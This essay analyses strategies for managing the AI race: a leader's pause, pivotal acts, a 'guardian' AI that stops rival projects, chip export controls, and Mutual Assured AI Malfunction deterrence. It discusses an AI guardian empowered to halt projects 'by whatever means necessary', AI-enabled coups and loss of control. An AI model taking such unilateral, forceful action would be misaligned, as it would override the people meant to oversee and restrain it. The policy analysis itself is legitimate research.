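Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which capabilities a country needs to lead in, by how much and for how long. A slightly better model does not give a country military dominance, which also depends on factories, energy, engineers and allies. If AI became powerful enough to outweigh all of these, Bauschard sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control it. This argument is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a lead to dominate China, but it matters less to a developer that only wants time to fix a model.

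Either way, the leader has to be willing to give up some of its lead. Anthropic's policy would require it to delay a dangerous model if it were clearly ahead, but Anthropic judges whether it is ahead and can rewrite the policy. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the industry police itself. Karpf points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race and preparing to sell shares while talking of a potential market of $30 trillion. A leader in that position could sincerely intend to stop, yet keep finding reasons to continue. This is the strongest objection to the lead strategy, which can work without rules for the followers, but only if someone outside the leading company has the power to make it stop.

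### Stopping everyone else

The first group with a powerful enough AI could instead end the race by using it to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one, which is called a pivotal act. The best-known example is a swarm of microscopic robots that destroys the world's AI chips, but Herd, in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, expects an early AGI to need slower and riskier methods.

The commenter's objection to Herd and Herd's reply both apply here. The commenter argued that if a first strike can win, a pivotal act must also be feasible. Herd replied that such an act may be bloody, and that the worst person able to carry it out may be the one who does.

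Delay makes it more likely that the group that stops its rivals will be a ruthless one. Suppose stopping all rivals would kill a million people this year and ten million next year, because the rivals are getting stronger. A decent group that refuses to kill a million people is very unlikely to agree to kill ten million, but a ruthless group might accept either. The unilateralist's curse also applies. If several groups could act, the first to do so will probably be one that overestimates its chance of success or the wisdom of its plans.

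Herd hopes that the first people to talk with a superhuman AGI will see the danger and declare a worldwide moratorium. They would share the benefits to win other governments over, enforce the ban with as little force as possible, and use their obedient AGI to work out how to build a value-aligned one. If there were only a few AGIs and their owners had similar values, the owners could do this together.

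A joint act would be safer than one by a single company, since the owners could restrain one another. But whoever enforced the ban would effectively be a world government, with the kind of power that plotters of an AI-enabled coup would want. Most people would have had no say in choosing it. Solving intent alignment would ensure the AI obeyed its orders, which would make it even more important who ran the government.

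### Can a safe AI guard against an unsafe one?

The blogger dynomight, in *The second system problem*, imagines a careful person who builds an AI that would never hurt anyone. A careless person admires it, builds another without the same precautions, and everyone dies. The first AI could have prevented this only if it was able to act as a guardian, and many ways of making an AI safe would leave it too weak for the job:

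- A guardian with limited abilities would lose to a more capable AI.
- One that only followed orders would lose to one that pursued its goals independently.
- One that only answered questions could not intervene at all.
- One with restricted access to the outside world could not stop a rival from stealing nuclear launch codes.

The builder could remove these limits, give the guardian control of weapons, and let it release viruses to counteract an enemy's plague. But if any remaining safety measure made the guardian slower or less well informed, an AI without that measure could still beat it. According to dynomight, the builder would then have to tell the guardian to stop all new AI projects by whatever means necessary, hope that no one could overcome its head start, or hope that safety did not make it less effective.

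This argument is most convincing once the dangerous AI exists. Before then, the guardian's opponents are people, who need chips, electricity and time. A fairly limited AI could search satellite images and sales records for secret data centres without outwitting a superintelligence. An established guardian might also have far more computing power than any newcomer, which could make up for some restrictions. How much computing power it would need depends on the offence–defence balance.

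Stopping projects early creates a political problem, however, because somebody has to tell the guardian which projects are dangerous, and many of the people it stopped would have done nothing wrong. A company that made that decision could use its guardian to shut down competitors by calling them unsafe. Building a strong enough guardian therefore also raises the question of who should give it orders.

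### Keeping chips from rivals

A coalition can slow other countries' AI development without attacking anyone, by refusing to sell them the chips that AI needs. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. These restrictions work only with help from other countries, because the most advanced chipmaking machines come from the Netherlands, and Taiwan and South Korea make most of the best chips and memory. This strategy assumes that computing power is essential to frontier AI, that members can keep their chips from reaching the countries they exclude, and that the countries that still have chips will be careful.

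Several recent estimates show how far behind China is. Epoch AI compared the chips that Nvidia and Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will make in 2026. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) used satellite images to estimate the size of one of China's largest AI data centres. For comparison, *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counted data centres of every kind.

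| What the estimate compares | American advantage | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of chips made in 2026, Nvidia against Huawei | About 26 times | Epoch AI |
| Computing power for training AI | About 16 times | ServerNews |
| Colossus 2 in Tennessee against Huawei's site in Horinger | About 14 times | Cottier and Bye |
| All AI computing power in 2027, with robust enforcement | 12 times | Rhodium Group |
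| All AI computing power in 2027, without it | 6 times | Rhodium Group |
| Electrical capacity of all data centres | 2.3 times | Everlyn and colleagues |

China is much closer to the United States in electrical capacity than in computing power, which suggests that its main shortage is good chips. Nvidia was already ahead in 2022, so US export controls did not create the whole gap, but they make it harder to close. Huawei cannot get enough high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that feed data to an AI processor. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

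Much of China's computing power has come through gaps in the export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in chips equal to 660,000 of Nvidia's H100s, about a third of China's total, with a possible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries. ServerNews puts this rented power at the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026, with a forecast of 2.8 million for the end of 2027. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the controls depend on officials being able to check who uses a chip after its sale and stop restricted companies from renting one, but the controls themselves provide no way to do either.

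The United States tried to close some of these gaps in November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. They also need one for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, countries from which chips might go on to China.

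Chinese models are closer to the frontier than the chip figures suggest. If the computing power needed to train an equally capable model keeps falling by about two thirds a year, the rate Scher and colleagues cited, a developer with a sixteenth of the leader's computing power would take about two and a half years to match one of the leader's models. If its computing power also nearly doubled each year, as forecasters expect China's to do in 2027, it would take about 19 months. The measured lag of Chinese models is about a third of that.

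The think tank behind the study reported by ServerNews attributes much of this to distillation. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) also credits more efficient models, better software and chips designed to comply with the export rules. National chip totals are only a rough guide, since a country can concentrate its chips on a few projects. The controls have probably lengthened the lag, but a large advantage in chips has produced only a modest lead.

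Commercial pressure affects this strategy too. Since January 2026, the United States has considered applications to sell China the H200, a chip more powerful than anything Huawei makes. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million of these chips would give China more computing power than its own factories could produce until at least 2028. Rhodium Group cites reports that the US Commerce Department paused an investigation into Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of supplying computing power to Chinese customers, after Nvidia's chief lawyer contacted the agency. The department restricted trade with Megaspeed on 23 November, after the story became public.

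Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that tighter controls would push China to make its own chips sooner. China is trying to become self-reliant anyway, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. On present evidence, Huang's objection is not a sufficient reason to reject the controls, although the coalition would eventually lose its influence over China if China succeeded in making its own chips.

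A stronger objection is that export controls don't make the leader careful. They help every American developer, including xAI, whose safety practices earned an F in the AI Safety Index. If American companies used the extra time to build more powerful models sooner, the controls might increase the danger. The coalition's other members would also have to trust Washington. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a US restriction on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models that applied even to citizens of the allies whose help the chip controls depend on. An ally might reasonably ask for a say in how the United States used its lead before helping to extend it.

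### Threatening to sabotage dangerous projects

Rival states could also hold one another back by force. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return. If a state tried to build a superintelligence, its rivals would fear that the state would dominate them or lose control of the AI, so they would sabotage the project. Because every state would expect this, none would try. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is already roughly the situation.

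A state would start by spying on a rival's project. It could then secretly tamper with the training data or the chips, openly hack the power and cooling systems or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. An underground data centre would have some protection, but it would take three to five times as long to build, and hackers and disloyal employees could still damage it.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) explains that such a standoff is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and sabotage it. To keep it stable, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that governments make clear which actions would provoke which response, build data centres far from cities, and agree not to fortify them, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences in 1972. They also suggest allowing inspections, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs chatbots.

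History gives this idea limited support. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists cyberattacks on the Iranian and North Korean nuclear programmes and Allied sabotage of Germany's during the Second World War. These cases show that governments will sabotage projects they fear. But Iran repaired the damage and continued enriching uranium, and North Korea built nuclear weapons. None of the three countries could have retaliated with a nuclear attack on the scale that China or the United States could.

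That difference is central to Rendall and colleagues' doubts. They find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late, and cyberattacks might not work. But they concede that a government might take the risk if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself, just as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

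By then there might be little time left. Suppose a state has a 10% chance each month of finding and disabling a rival's project. A project that takes 12 months has a 28% chance of escaping. If AI made the work ten times faster, the chance would rise to 88%. A threat that seems credible against a slow project could therefore fail against a fast one, which is the kind governments fear most.

Better security would also weaken the threat. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and secret sabotage, missile strikes would be the only option left, making the standoff dangerously unstable. But developers need strong security to protect their models from theft. OpenAI and Anthropic both tightened theirs after the break-ins of 2026, and the same measures would make it harder for a foreign government to disrupt their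 training.

Secret sabotage also makes a poor warning. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs often go wrong unpredictably, which would help a saboteur avoid detection. But a developer that mistakes an attack for a bug will try again, and one that wrongly blames sabotage for a failed run may retaliate. David Abecassis, one of Scher's coauthors, has argued that MAIM would need changes to meet the conditions for deterrence.

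To make MAIM safer, governments would have to agree on which projects were unacceptable, let inspectors into data centres and limit the centres' defences. These measures look much like the treaty MAIM was meant to replace. The threat of sabotage might give governments a reason to agree to them, which is probably the proposal's most useful contribution. But the threat restrains a government only when a rival feels threatened. A ruler who used an obedient AI to take permanent control at home, without alarming any foreign power, would have little to fear from sabotage.
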